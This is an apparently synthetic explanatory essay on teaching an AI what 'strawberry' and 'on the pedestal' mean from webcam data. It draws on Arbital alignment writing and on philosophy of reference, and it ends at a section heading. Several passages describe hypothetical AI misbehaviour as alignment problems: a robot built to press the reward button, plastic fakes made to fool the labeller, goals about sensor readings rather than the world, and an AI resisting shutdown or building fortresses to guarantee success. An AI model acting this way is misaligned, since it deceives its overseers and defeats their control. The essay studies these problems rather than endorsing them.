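# Teaching an AI What "Strawberry" and "Pedestal" Mean from Camera Data

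## The task: one strawberry on the pedestal in front of the camera

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of the literature deals with large questions, such as which values a very powerful system should serve. A smaller, underlying problem is how to teach an AI which things an everyday word refers to, so that it brings about the real thing and not something that merely resembles it. The usual example is a strawberry on a pedestal.

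Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, posed the task in 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The instruction in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* is "Make there be a strawberry on the pedestal in front of your webcam." A person could buy a strawberry at the supermarket and put it there without needing a definition of the fruit. She would hardly think of using a photograph or a plastic strawberry instead, and if the room held three pedestals, she would look to see which one the camera faced. She relies on knowledge that the instruction doesn't state, and the difficulty is getting that knowledge into a machine.

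The AI in the example is a Task AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system with broad abilities that carries out limited tasks for its users and has no open-ended aims of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which acts on long-term goals without waiting for orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe: a task comes to an end, the AI can stop and ask its users when something is unclear, and it needs no more power than the task requires. Specifying what counts as completing one task should also be simpler than specifying everything people value. The article describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The pedestal task is limited in this way because one strawberry completes it.

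People used to chatbots may wonder why the users would teach the task with a camera when the instruction is already in plain English. *Task identification problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats the problem as mainly one of communication, but allows that some AI designs might represent tasks in a form that rules out language and leaves the users with labelled cases. Language models have since made the sentence easy to handle, but a system that can explain how a plastic strawberry differs from a real one doesn't necessarily have the real one as its aim. The word must also be connected to a physical object in front of the camera, and the camera version of the task makes that requirement explicit.

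### Two users and a button

Yudkowsky splits the teaching between two people so that their causal roles stay distinct. User1 chooses objects, some of them strawberries and some not, and puts them in front of the webcam, on or off the pedestal. User2 watches the scene and presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. In one session, she might press it for a strawberry on the pedestal, but not for the same strawberry on the floor or for a tomato on the pedestal. The AI therefore has to learn both a kind of object and a place from the same button presses.

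In the use phase of the Arbital example, which follows this training phase, the AI supplies its own objects, perhaps with User2 still pressing the button as feedback. The training objects were all things that User1 thought of and could get hold of, but a capable AI may come up with objects that no one would have brought in from a shop. Yudkowsky mentions a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool User2, and a small robot that runs over to the button and presses it. Both would get the button pressed without giving the users what they wanted, though whether the labels actually favour the press over the fruit is a separate question.

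### Some vocabulary from machine learning

A labelled example is an input paired with the answer the learner should give. Here the input *x* is a webcam image, and the label *y* is 1 if User2 pressed the button and 0 if she did not. A classifier is a learned function *f* that outputs whether, or how probably, an input belongs to a category. Training adjusts *f* until *f*(*x*) is close to *y* across the examples, so that it will hopefully also give the right answer for new images.

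Each of these pairs consists of a grid of pixels and the state of a button, so none of them contains a strawberry. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) says that a teacher who holds up a strawberry is trying to convey that a certain cause of the picture is a strawberry, not that the arrangement of pixels is one. An AI that learned only about pixels might carry out its task by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam.

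To have a goal about the cause of its observations, the AI needs a world model, which is what it has learned about how things are and how they produce those observations. Latent variables are the things in this model that the AI doesn't observe directly but that explain what it does observe. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an example. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, which changes step by step according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of live cells that, in empty space, reappears every four steps one square further right and one square further down. If scientists had only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each detected only whether its own cell was alive, a glider heading down that diagonal would trigger the first sensor and, a hundred steps later, the second. Scientists who noticed the delay could explain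 it by supposing that something travels between the two cells. The glider is a latent variable in this explanation because neither sensor detects it directly.

For an AI with a webcam, the strawberry has the same standing, as do the supermarket, the strawberry's position on the pedestal, and User2's belief about what she is looking at. Arbital links these in a causal chain that starts at a strawberry farm, passes through User1's hands, the pedestal, and User2's eyes and judgement, and ends at the button. The users want the AI's goal to be about the strawberry and its position, which are in the middle of the chain, but the evidence they supply comes from the end.

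### What the problem includes and what it leaves out

*Goal-concept identification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) separates understanding a goal from planning how to achieve it. An AI that mugged a shopper for her strawberries and set one on the pedestal would have understood the goal but chosen a bad plan. The problem includes distinguishing an edible strawberry from a plastic one and a harmless strawberry from a poisonous one, with the aim of learning a concept good enough for the request to just give Sally a strawberry. It excludes choosing an acceptable plan, the side effects of carrying it out, and identifying every component of human value. Yudkowsky also sets aside philosophical doubts about what people ought to mean by "strawberry", assuming that they have a serviceable idea of it as long as nobody is trying to trick them.

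The pedestal problem is one of goal specification, which other work of the time also separates from the problem of carrying out a goal safely. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of an AI ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI must first have the right goal, though it may have only the pixels of a picture of a pink car to learn it from. Separately, it must *just* paint the cars. It must not paint everything else pink to be safe, run over people standing near the cars, use poisonous paint, or gather more resources than the job requires, and it must stop safely when someone presses an abort button. Taylor (2016), an agenda covering eight research areas, likewise separates work that makes intended goals easier to specify from work on systems that avoid large side effects even when the specification is imperfect.

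The boundary is a sensible one for getting started, but it leaks in two places. A strawberry with poison in it is still, botanically, a strawberry. What disqualifies it is that Sally is going to eat it, so a small piece of what people value has already found its way into the "local" concept. And the assumption that nobody is trying to trick the users is safe for User1's shopping basket. It is much less safe once an AI searches for objects that will pass as strawberries, because a search of that kind can turn up convincing fakes without any intention to deceive. (How much vagueness the word carries even among honest speakers is a question of its own.)

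### What is a goal concept, and where would it be?

In the comments on the goal-concept article, alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, objected to how Yudkowsky had posed the problem. He thought it would be hard to reason clearly about such problems, or even to tell which were real, until someone explained what goals and concepts are. He accepted that concrete puzzles are worth posing before the theory exists, but he wanted at least a rough picture of a powerful AI system in which the questions made sense.

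Yudkowsky defined a concept as a way of sorting states of the world, or of a slice of it, into positive and negative instances, either sharply or by degrees. For an agent that accepts any good-enough outcome, a goal concept describes the set of worlds the agent tries to steer into. It can be written as a function *G*, where *G*(*w*) = 1 if a possible outcome *w* fulfils the task and 0 otherwise. If the agent instead ranks outcomes, *G* is replaced by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

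A good classifier is not enough, because the classifier *f* takes images as input, while *G* takes worlds. A real strawberry, a good plastic one and a monitor in front of the lens showing a strawberry can all produce the same image *x*, so *f* must give the same answer for all three, but *G* must accept only the real strawberry.

Christiano then asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal, and whether the problem was just value learning (getting an AI to learn what people want) in the special case where the wants are simple, local and philosophically straightforward. Yudkowsky more or less agreed, but he wanted separate terms for learning an arbitrary criterion for outcomes and for learning human values as a whole.

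The definition seems to answer about half of the original objection, because it says what sort of mathematical object *G* is but not where to find it in a machine. Yudkowsky had in mind idealised agents with unlimited computing power, whose goal a designer can write down as a separate part. He conceded that a separable goal is harder to identify in a neural network that learns how to act through reinforcement. A comment under Soares's essay *A central AI alignment problem* gives the kind of sketch Christiano was asking for, in which a model-based AI selects a world model, a reward function and a plan separately. In such a system, the strawberry problem is to make the reward function refer to the right variable in the world model. A network that learns to act from end to end may have no separate reward function inside it, and "its goal" could then be little more than a summary of what it tends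 to do. Today's leading systems are large neural networks without clearly separated parts, so the objection has probably become stronger since 2016.

Christiano also proposed a way to make the question definite. Discussing a burrito in the comments on Arbital's list of open subproblems, he separated two goals. The first is for the AI to extend "burrito" to new cases in the way people intend. The second is to define a burrito as whatever would be accepted, given enough time, by an identification process that people could actually run, and to ask only that the AI make no mistakes about the verdict. He felt hopeless about the first and fairly optimistic about the second, although he thought it too would require solving several big research problems. Applied to the pedestal, his proposal would replace User2's glance with a proper inspection, perhaps with a knife and a microscope. If a plastic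 strawberry passed, that would suggest a weak inspection rather than a wrong concept. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about whether anyone could build an inspection good enough to withstand a very capable AI, and Christiano took Yudkowsky to see no realistic prospect of it.

### The other strawberry problem

Readers who know strawberries from discussions of AI risk are probably thinking of a different task. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky says that almost all of the difficulty of alignment is present in getting an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cellular, but not the molecular, level. He chose this task because no existing method can do it, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology. He also wants the AI to do it without wrecking everything else. To push its probability of success as close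 to 1 as it can, an AI might build more superintelligences to help, prevent people from shutting it down, or put up giant fortresses around the strawberries.

Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, divides the challenge into three tests. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires the AI to be capable. Copying a strawberry and not something else shows that its makers can direct it. Doing nothing further shows either that it is corrigible, which roughly means that it accepts limits and correction from the people in charge, or that it has absorbed a subtle human sense of what counts as doing nothing. Some readers of the essay doubted that the challenge is a fair test, because an AI that cared about people might well refuse to do nothing afterwards.

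The pedestal task requires none of the other task's engineering, since a supermarket strawberry will do, and its instructions don't mention stopping. Both tasks include Soares's test of direction, but the pedestal task isolates one part of it, which is whether the AI has been working towards what its users had in mind. An AI could fail that part with no new technology and no harm to anyone by leaving a piece of painted plastic on the pedestal.

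### Four questions

The first question is what the users mean by "strawberry" and "on the pedestal." If they would disagree about whether a borderline fruit counts as a strawberry, or whether a strawberry on a saucer counts as on the pedestal, then no amount of data about their wishes will settle the case, because they have no shared answer.

Even if the users do agree, they still have to ask what their examples show. If User1 happened to bring only strawberries and grey stones, the presses would fit "red thing on the pedestal" just as well as "strawberry on the pedestal", and the users might never notice.

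The AI's model could predict the webcam image extremely well even if nothing in the model corresponds to the strawberry itself, as distinct from its appearance, or if the model divides the contents of the room in a way no person would recognise.

Finally, an AI's goal can be sensory or environmental. Certain sensor readings are enough to satisfy a sensory goal, but only a certain state of the world outside the sensors satisfies an environmental goal. An AI might model the strawberry, the pedestal and User2 accurately and still work only to get the right picture on the webcam.

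## What makes something a strawberry

User2 can recognise a strawberry without being able to say what makes it one. Philosophers and psychologists have developed three main accounts. On the similarity account, a thing is a strawberry if it is enough like typical strawberries. On the shared-nature account, it must have the same underlying nature as the things people have pointed at when using the word. On the use account, strawberries are a group people formed for some purpose, such as cooking, and another purpose might require a different group. Ordinary supermarket strawberries qualify on all three accounts. A poisoned strawberry or a lump of strawberry cells from a laboratory qualifies on some but not others, so an AI could recognise everything in front of it and still have the wrong concept.

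### Similarity to typical examples

Philosophers long thought of a concept as a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Such a list is hard to write for strawberries. Requiring them to be red would exclude the pale varieties that some growers sell, and requiring them to be sweet would exclude many of the strawberries that supermarkets sell in winter.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people readily judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she had American students rate how well various items fitted their idea of a category. Oranges and apples came near the top for fruit, and olives near the bottom. To find out what makes an example typical, Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people in *Family Resemblances* (1975) to list the attributes of twenty fruits, including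 strawberries, and of twenty items in each of five other categories. They weighted each attribute by how many of the twenty items in the category had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. The highest-scoring items were mostly the ones that people had rated as most typical.

A simple classifier can work in the same way. Let *a*ᵢ(*x*) be 1 if the object *x* has attribute *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of that attribute among known strawberries. The score is

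*S*(*x*) = *w*₁*a*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*a*₂(*x*) + …

and *x* counts as a strawberry if *S*(*x*) is above some threshold. (Rosch herself later warned that her findings about typicality were not a theory of how the mind represents categories.) The rule copes well with a pale strawberry or one that has lost its leaves, because no single attribute is essential.

The result depends on which attributes the list includes, though. If it includes only what a webcam can register, a wax strawberry may score higher than most real ones, since its maker can give it a perfect shape and colour. Adding weight, smell and taste would exclude the wax one, but a better imitation might pass those tests too.

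### A shared nature

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), used a science-fiction story to argue that appearance doesn't determine what a word applies to. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, where people speak English. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first report that Twin Earth has water, then correct the report after analysing the liquid.

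Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. He supposes that Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Oscar₁'s word "water" still applies to H₂O, and Oscar₂'s applies to XYZ. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", because nothing in the two men's minds differs and so the difference must come from their surroundings.

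Putnam argues that even in 1750 the word "water" didn't cover both liquids, because of how people teach a word by pointing. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of science, and people can be wrong about it for centuries without the word changing its meaning. Putnam also imagines showing Archimedes a metal that passed every ancient test for gold but behaved differently from gold when melted. He thinks Archimedes would have come to doubt that it was gold, and would have agreed that it wasn't once he heard about its structure.

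When the speaker defines a word by pointing at a sample, she assumes that the sample is like most of what people call by that name. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the definition. So one plastic strawberry in User1's shopping wouldn't make plastic part of the concept. If half the shopping were plastic, it would be harder to say what the samples had defined.

Putnam separates two ways of reading such a definition. Applied to strawberries, they are:

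1. In any possible world *W*, *x* is a strawberry if it is the same kind of fruit as the things the users point at in *W*.
2. In any possible world *W*, *x* is a strawberry if it is the same kind of fruit as the things the users point at in the actual world.

Putnam defends the version tied to the actual world. Saul Kripke independently reached a similar view in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in January 1970. He calls a word "rigid" if it refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. The choice affects the AI because its goal concept *G* has to sort possible outcomes. If the standard could vary with the outcome, the AI might complete its task by bringing about a world in which the users point at tomatoes and call them strawberries. Tying the standard to the actual samples prevents this, because a tomato then doesn't count as a strawberry whatever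 the users come to call it. Kripke says more generally in a footnote that we describe other possible situations in our own language, and that what the people in those situations would say is irrelevant.

Putnam's other main idea is the division of linguistic labour. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are identical. His word "elm" still refers only to elms, because some people in his community can tell them apart. User2 is in much the same position with strawberries. An AI might have a complete model of her psychology and still not know what her word "strawberry" refers to, because that also depends on the fruits she learned it from and the experts she would defer to.

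Most philosophers of language seem to have accepted the conclusion. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). Externalism is the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. There is more disagreement about exactly what the arguments prove. In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, Koslicki (2008) argues that they show only that words for natural kinds aren't shorthand for descriptions, not that these words are rigid. Even her weaker conclusion is a problem for anyone hoping to define the goal by listing the features that speakers have in mind.

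### What the pointing picks out

So far this report has relied mostly on samples to fix what a word means, but a sample has many properties, and pointing at it doesn't show which of them count. In W. V. Quine's classic example, from *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist is studying an untranslated language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit" would fit equally well, since all of them are present whenever a rabbit is. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that gavagai, but she would first have to decide which local expression means "the same", and by deciding differently she could keep any of the rival translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of them is right.

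Quine's alternative meanings for "strawberry" are mostly harmless when the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. Wherever there is a strawberry there are undetached strawberry parts, so an AI aiming at either would choose the same objects.

The qua problem (*qua* is Latin for "as"), which Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss in *Language and Reality* (1987), is more troublesome. The thing User1 holds up is a fruit, but it is also part of a plant of a certain species, a red surface and something to eat. If the samples stood for the species, a strawberry leaf would count as a strawberry. If they stood for a red surface, a snooker ball would count too, and if they stood for a foodstuff, the AI might offer a slice of melon. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* raises the same difficulty with a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry, which might be examples of red fruits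 or just of red objects. These readings would classify common household objects differently.

The usual remedy is to say what sort of thing one is pointing at. Kripke discusses the philosopher Peter Geach's view that someone naming a person by pointing must add something like "that man", or the audience could take the name to be for a nose. Putnam's definitions also name the sort of thing, using what he calls markers, as in "this (fruit) is a lemon". Kripke adds that the sort need not be correct, because a person who names "that star" may have named a planet. Devitt and Sterelny also conclude that pointing needs some description.

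Defining "strawberry" in terms of "fruit" works well between people, who already share the word "fruit". An AI would first need the concept of fruit, which is also hard to define because botanists and greengrocers use the word differently.

### How natural a kind is the garden strawberry?

To a botanist, the red flesh of a strawberry is the swollen end of the flower's stalk, and the "seeds" on the outside are the fruits, each with a single seed inside it. So a strawberry is not a botanical berry, although tomatoes and bananas are. Under this definition, a request to put one fruit on the pedestal could be met with a single speck from the strawberry's surface.

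The garden strawberry, *Fragaria* × *ananassa*, is a hybrid of two American species that crossed in European gardens in the eighteenth century. Breeders have since selected it for size, flavour and shelf life. Growers multiply it from runners, so a whole field may consist of copies of one plant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. The garden strawberry is a doubtful case by that standard, because human interests and actions produced it. But people didn't invent its biology. Garden strawberries share ancestors and many genes, and someone who has studied a few can predict a lot about the next one.

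How natural the kind is also depends on what one expects of natural kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes three prominent views, of which essentialism is the most demanding. According to essentialism, all members of a kind share some property that makes them what they are, as all gold has atomic number 79. Putnam seems to have had something similar in mind when he wrote that a lemon must have the genetic code of a lemon. That is hard to make precise for a crop whose varieties differ genetically and whose wild parents are close relatives. (Lemons are hybrids too, as it happens.)

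Strawberries fit better with the view that a kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because something keeps them together. In strawberries, inheritance does this, with help from breeders. A cluster can support good predictions even if its boundaries are unclear.

Putnam also allowed for words that cover more than one underlying nature. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but quite different chemistry. "Strawberry" may be a mild case, since it covers the garden hybrid and several wild species.

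### Grouping by use

The remaining view in the encyclopedia's list is the philosopher John Dupré's promiscuous realism, which holds that the similarities between organisms are real and that there are many legitimate ways to group them. In *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981), Dupré pointed out that the lily family, as botanists then defined it, included onions and garlic. This classification was reasonable for botany but would mislead a cook. In *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), he conceded that biologists might still converge on a single conception of species, though he thought the evidence was against it. He argued that without a privileged scientific scheme, the overlapping kinds of ordinary language deserve more weight. On this view, the culinary category "strawberry" is as legitimate a kind as *Fragaria* × *ananassa*.

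Even if use decides where a category's boundary goes, people can't draw it wherever they like, argues Zack Davis (2019) in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, an essay on whether dolphins are fish. Ancient sailors had good reason to use one word for everything with fins that swam in the sea. If they learned that an unfamiliar animal belonged to the group, they could correctly expect it to have a streamlined body. But about 97% of known fish species lay eggs, and anyone who expected the same of dolphins would be wrong. The sailors' interests determined which properties they paid attention to, but which of those properties went together depended on the animals.

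Davis gives a numerical example. Suppose some objects cluster around the values (1, 2, 3) and an equal number cluster around (2, 4, 6). If one category covers both clusters, its second and third values average 3 and 4.5. Someone who sees a first value of 2 and relies only on the category will predict 3 and 4.5, when the right answer is about 4 and 6. People can use one word for both clusters, but they lose information when they do. If one word covered both real and plastic strawberries, people couldn't tell from the word whether they could eat one.

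Putnam comes close to this position. He says two samples are the same liquid if they agree in *important* physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. He allows that someone might call XYZ "water" if she were using it as water. He also says it depends on the context whether animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had silicon chemistry would be tigers. The shared-nature and use accounts are thus less opposed than they appear, because people's interests determine which properties are relevant, and whether the thing on the pedestal has those properties is a matter of fact.

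### When appearance and inner nature come apart

Putnam's argument relies on a claim about what speakers intend, and psychologists can test claims of that sort. Frank Keil did so with children, in experiments described in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). He told stories to children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, roughly five to ten years old. In one story, doctors dye a raccoon black, give it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it. The children saw a picture of the result, which looked like a skunk, and were asked whether it was a skunk or a raccoon.

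Most of the youngest children said the raccoon was now a skunk, while most of the oldest said it was still a raccoon. But when the story was about a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder, children of all ages tended to agree that it had become a bird feeder. Even the youngest generally refused to accept that a porcupine could become a cactus by being made to look like one.

The older children's answers are what Putnam would predict for animals, and the coffeepot answers fit the use account. But the raccoon kept its organs, its parents and its past, so this story alone can't show which of them the children thought important. The study also concerned animals and household objects, and a garden strawberry has something in common with each, because it is a living thing that people have bred for a purpose.

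### Seven hard cases

The table applies the three accounts to seven objects that an AI might put on the pedestal. The shared-nature column is based on biological make-up and ancestry, and the use column assumes someone wants to eat the strawberry.

| Object | Similar to typical examples? | Same underlying nature? | Serves as a strawberry in the kitchen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax model | Yes by sight, no by taste or touch | No | No |
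| Poisoned fruit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unripe fruit | Only partly: it is green and hard | Yes | Not yet |
| Wild strawberry | Mostly, though it is small | Yes for the genus, no for the garden hybrid | Yes |
| Gene-edited fruit | Yes, unless the edit changes its look or taste | Yes after a small edit, unclear after many | Yes, if it is safe and tastes right |
| Lab-grown tissue | No, unless someone moulds it into shape | Right cells, but no whole fruit | Perhaps in a smoothie, hardly on a plate |
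| Exact atomic copy | Yes | Yes by structure, no by ancestry | Yes |

Only the wax model fails on all three accounts, though it passes on similarity if that means looking like a strawberry. The accounts conflict most clearly over the poisoned fruit, which passes on similarity and nature and fails only because Sally is going to eat it.

A fruit with one edited gene is surely still a strawberry, and one with ten thousand might not be, but nothing in the word "strawberry" determines how many edits it takes to make the difference. Lab-grown strawberry tissue raises the qua problem again, because the samples were both strawberry cells and whole fruits, and until now nobody has had much reason to say which the word meant.

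The atomic copy is hard to classify because "underlying nature" can mean what a thing is made of now or where it came from. Kripke argued that a table made from a different block of wood would have been a different table, however similar it looked. By the same reasoning, the copy is a different object from the original. But it may still be a strawberry, and any strawberry will complete the task. The Alignment Research Center would still reject the copy, because its properties don't occur together for the usual reason.

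### When nobody is trying to fool anyone

Yudkowsky assumes that people know well enough what they mean when nobody is trying to trick them. The three accounts help explain why this assumption holds in a supermarket. An object there that looks like a strawberry nearly always has the right ancestry and is fit to eat. User2 doesn't need to know which of these properties she cares about, because they usually come together.

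The assumption is a little shaky even in a garden where nobody is deceiving anyone. User1 might count a hard green fruit as a strawberry while User2 does not, and a botanist and a cook might disagree about a wild one. These disagreements are minor, and the users could usually settle them by talking for a minute.

An inventive AI creates a larger problem. A strawberry's properties occur together only because strawberries come from strawberry plants, and a system that can mould, print or culture objects can produce some properties without the others. If it searches for the easiest object to make that passes a test of appearance, it will tend to find one that looks like a strawberry but has few of the other properties, such as Arbital's plastic strawberry.

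A calculation in Davis's essay shows how quickly a good sign can lose its value. If two thirds of jobs are low-paid with a modest title and one third are high-paid with a grand title, the title reveals the pay completely and carries about 0.92 bits of information. If employers then give grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs, the figure drops to about 0.25 bits. The same arithmetic applies to the pedestal. If a third of the objects on it are real strawberries, a third are perfect imitations and a third are obviously something else, an object that looks like a strawberry has only an even chance of being one.

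The users would also have no settled opinion about some of the new objects. Putnam discusses an example from Rogers Albritton in which people discover that all pencils are, and always have been, living organisms. He allows that they might say either that pencils had turned out to be organisms or that there were no pencils. If an AI asked User2 about a cube of strawberry tissue, she might answer confidently. But she could be deciding on the spot rather than reporting what she had meant all along, and User1 might well decide differently.

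The task needs only one strawberry, so the designers may not have to choose between the accounts. They could tell the AI to use only objects that count as strawberries under all three accounts, which is close to the idea behind conservative concepts. This would exclude some wild strawberries, and the AI would have to find out where an object came from and whether it was safe to eat, neither of which it can see through a webcam.

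## What fixes which place "on the pedestal" means

Any strawberry will complete the task, but it has to go on one particular pedestal. An identical pedestal from the same workshop won't do, so although resemblance helps identify strawberries, the users can't specify their pedestal by resemblance alone. They already have the pedestal and only need to tell the AI which one it is, so it hardly matters to them that pedestals are artefacts, and that an upturned bucket could become one if people began displaying things on it. In the original Arbital article, Yudkowsky notes that the designers have to identify the pedestal as well as strawberries, but the discussion that follows is almost entirely about strawberries. His instruction identifies the pedestal by its relation to something else, as the one "in front of your webcam".

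### A phrase that depends on who hears it

In *Demonstratives* (1977), the philosopher David Kaplan studied words such as "I", "here" and "that", which he called indexicals. The meaning of an indexical is a rule that determines what it refers to in each context. For example, "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The indexical in the pedestal task is "your", so the same instruction given to a different AI would be about a different webcam and probably a different pedestal.

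The rule alone doesn't fix what some indexicals refer to. A speaker who says "that" must also show which thing she means, usually by pointing, and Kaplan calls such words true demonstratives. "Here" needs no pointing in "I am in here", but it does in "In two weeks, I will be here", said with a finger on a map. The users have done something close to pointing by aiming the webcam at a pedestal.

There are still two ways to turn the phrase into a goal concept. Let *c* be the situation in which the users give the instruction, and *w* a possible outcome.

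1. *G*₁(*w*) = 1 if, in *w*, there is a strawberry on whichever pedestal is in front of the webcam in *w*.
2. *G*₂(*w*) = 1 if, in *w*, there is a strawberry on *p*, where *p* is the pedestal that was in front of the webcam in *c*.

The choice is similar to whether to define "strawberry" by what the users point at in each possible world or by what they point at in the actual world. An AI with the goal *G*₁ could complete its task by carrying its webcam to a bakery that has a strawberry on a pedestal in the window, but doing so would not help an AI with the goal *G*₂.

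Kaplan argues that demonstratives work in the second way. In his example, he points at Paul and says, "He now lives in Princeton." If Paul and Charles had disguised themselves as each other and swapped places, he would have pointed at Charles and said something about Charles. But what he actually said is about Paul, so whether it would still have been true if they had swapped depends on where Paul would be living, whatever he looked like. By the same reasoning, if a prankster swaps two pedestals before the users say "that pedestal", they mean the new one, and if he swaps them afterwards, they meant the old one, wherever it has gone.

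However, the instruction uses a description rather than the word "that", and descriptions can pick out different things in different possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of "the person who invented bifocals", which would have referred to someone else if someone else had invented them. Kaplan coined "dthat" to make a description refer, in every possible world, to the thing it picks out in the actual one. English speakers have no such word and rely on common sense, so designers who want *G*₂ have to build that choice in.

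### Moving the camera and the pedestal

Suppose someone knocks the webcam after the users have given the instruction, so that it now faces a second pedestal by the door. *G*₁ switches to the new pedestal, but the users would surely want the old one, which *G*₂ keeps. *G*₂ isn't always right, though. Kaplan mentions the telephone message "I am not here now", in which "now" means when the caller hears it, not when it was recorded. Similarly, if a robot touring a museum is told to keep a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam, the instruction may mean whichever pedestal the webcam faces in each room.

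If User1 slides the pedestal a metre to the left, *G*₁ and *G*₂ still agree as long as the pedestal stays in view. Both conflict with a third reading, in which the users meant a place in the room. Someone arranging a photograph, for example, might want the strawberry in a particular spot and not care which stand holds it. If User1 sells the pedestal to someone in another city, the AI would do better to ask what the users want than to take the strawberry there.

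A second pedestal causes more trouble if it is already beside the first when the users speak. Kaplan describes a speaker who points at two intertwined vines and says "that vine", which fails to refer because the pointing picks out more than one vine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin McGinn takes "that F" to refer to the first F on a line extended from the pointing finger. An engineer could easily apply this rule to a webcam by extending a line from the centre of the lens, but it would select a pedestal on the line at the far end of the room over a nearer one a few centimetres off it. Kaplan later decided that the speaker's intention matters and that the gesture only expresses it. Jeffrey King requires both that the speaker intend the object and that an attentive hearer would take her to intend it.

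Intentions can also conflict. User2 might mean the pedestal that is both in front of the webcam and marble, not having noticed that these are two different pedestals. Saying "the left one" might not help, because if she is facing the webcam, her left is the webcam's right. In such a case the AI can't determine from the geometry which pedestal she means, but it can ask her.

When someone carries the webcam into another room, the AI also has to realise that it has moved. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, explains why this takes more than knowledge of the building. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, who turned out to be him. He had believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he checked his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." Similarly, two lost campers can agree with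 every sentence in their guidebook and disagree about which lake is in front of them. An AI might have a floor plan showing that camera 3 faces the marble pedestal in room B, and still not know where to put the strawberry because it doesn't know that it is looking through camera 3.

Perry calls beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs", and says they have to change with the context. Rip Van Winkle woke up after twenty years with his old locating beliefs and was wrong about nearly everything, including his age. If the users switch the AI off, carry it to a similar room and switch it on again, it may still believe that the pedestal in front of it is the users' pedestal.

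Ruth Millikan disputes the link between indexicals and action. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), she argues that an agent generally doesn't need to take account of how an indexical relates to what it refers to, and that the relations it does need are generally of another kind. A robot arm putting down a strawberry needs the distance and direction from its gripper to the pedestal, regardless of how anyone referred to the pedestal. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintained that there are essential indexicals in his original sense. The dispute probably changes little for the designers, because on either view something in the machine must connect the pedestal in the image with the arm that the machine itself controls.

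### What counts as "on"

Once the AI has identified the right pedestal, it needs to identify the right relation between the strawberry and the pedestal. Usually, a strawberry on a pedestal touches it, and the pedestal holds the strawberry up. A simple test for support is whether the strawberry would fall if someone took the pedestal away.

A strawberry can touch a pedestal without being supported by it, for example if it hangs from a thread and just brushes the pedestal. It can also be supported without touching, if it has a magnet inside and hovers above magnets in the pedestal. Most people would probably say that neither strawberry is properly on the pedestal, though they might hesitate over the magnetic one. A strawberry glued to the underside of an overhanging top is both touching and supported, but it is under the top, not on it. A clock can be on a wall, however, so the rule that support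 must come from below has more to do with pedestals and tables than with the word "on".

A strawberry on a plate on the pedestal doesn't touch the pedestal, but hardly anyone would object to calling it "on the pedestal". Saying that *x* is on *y* if *y* supports *x* directly, or if *x* is on something that is on *y*, would allow for plates, but it would also put every strawberry on the pedestal on the floor, because the pedestal is on the floor. User2 uses the button to tell those two cases apart. People seem to ignore a thing in between if it is small and belongs with the object, as a plate does. They would be less willing to say that a strawberry is on the pedestal if it were on the hat of a man standing on the pedestal.

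A strawberry under a glass cover is still on the pedestal, because the cover doesn't change the strawberry's contact with the pedestal or how the pedestal supports it. Sally may disagree if the cover is locked and she wanted to eat the strawberry, though the cover is an improvement if she only wanted to look at it.

A camera can show that a strawberry is touching the pedestal, or at least that there is no visible gap, but it can't show that the pedestal is supporting it. A scale in the top of the pedestal would measure support directly, but it couldn't distinguish a strawberry from a pebble of the same weight.

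### From pixels to places

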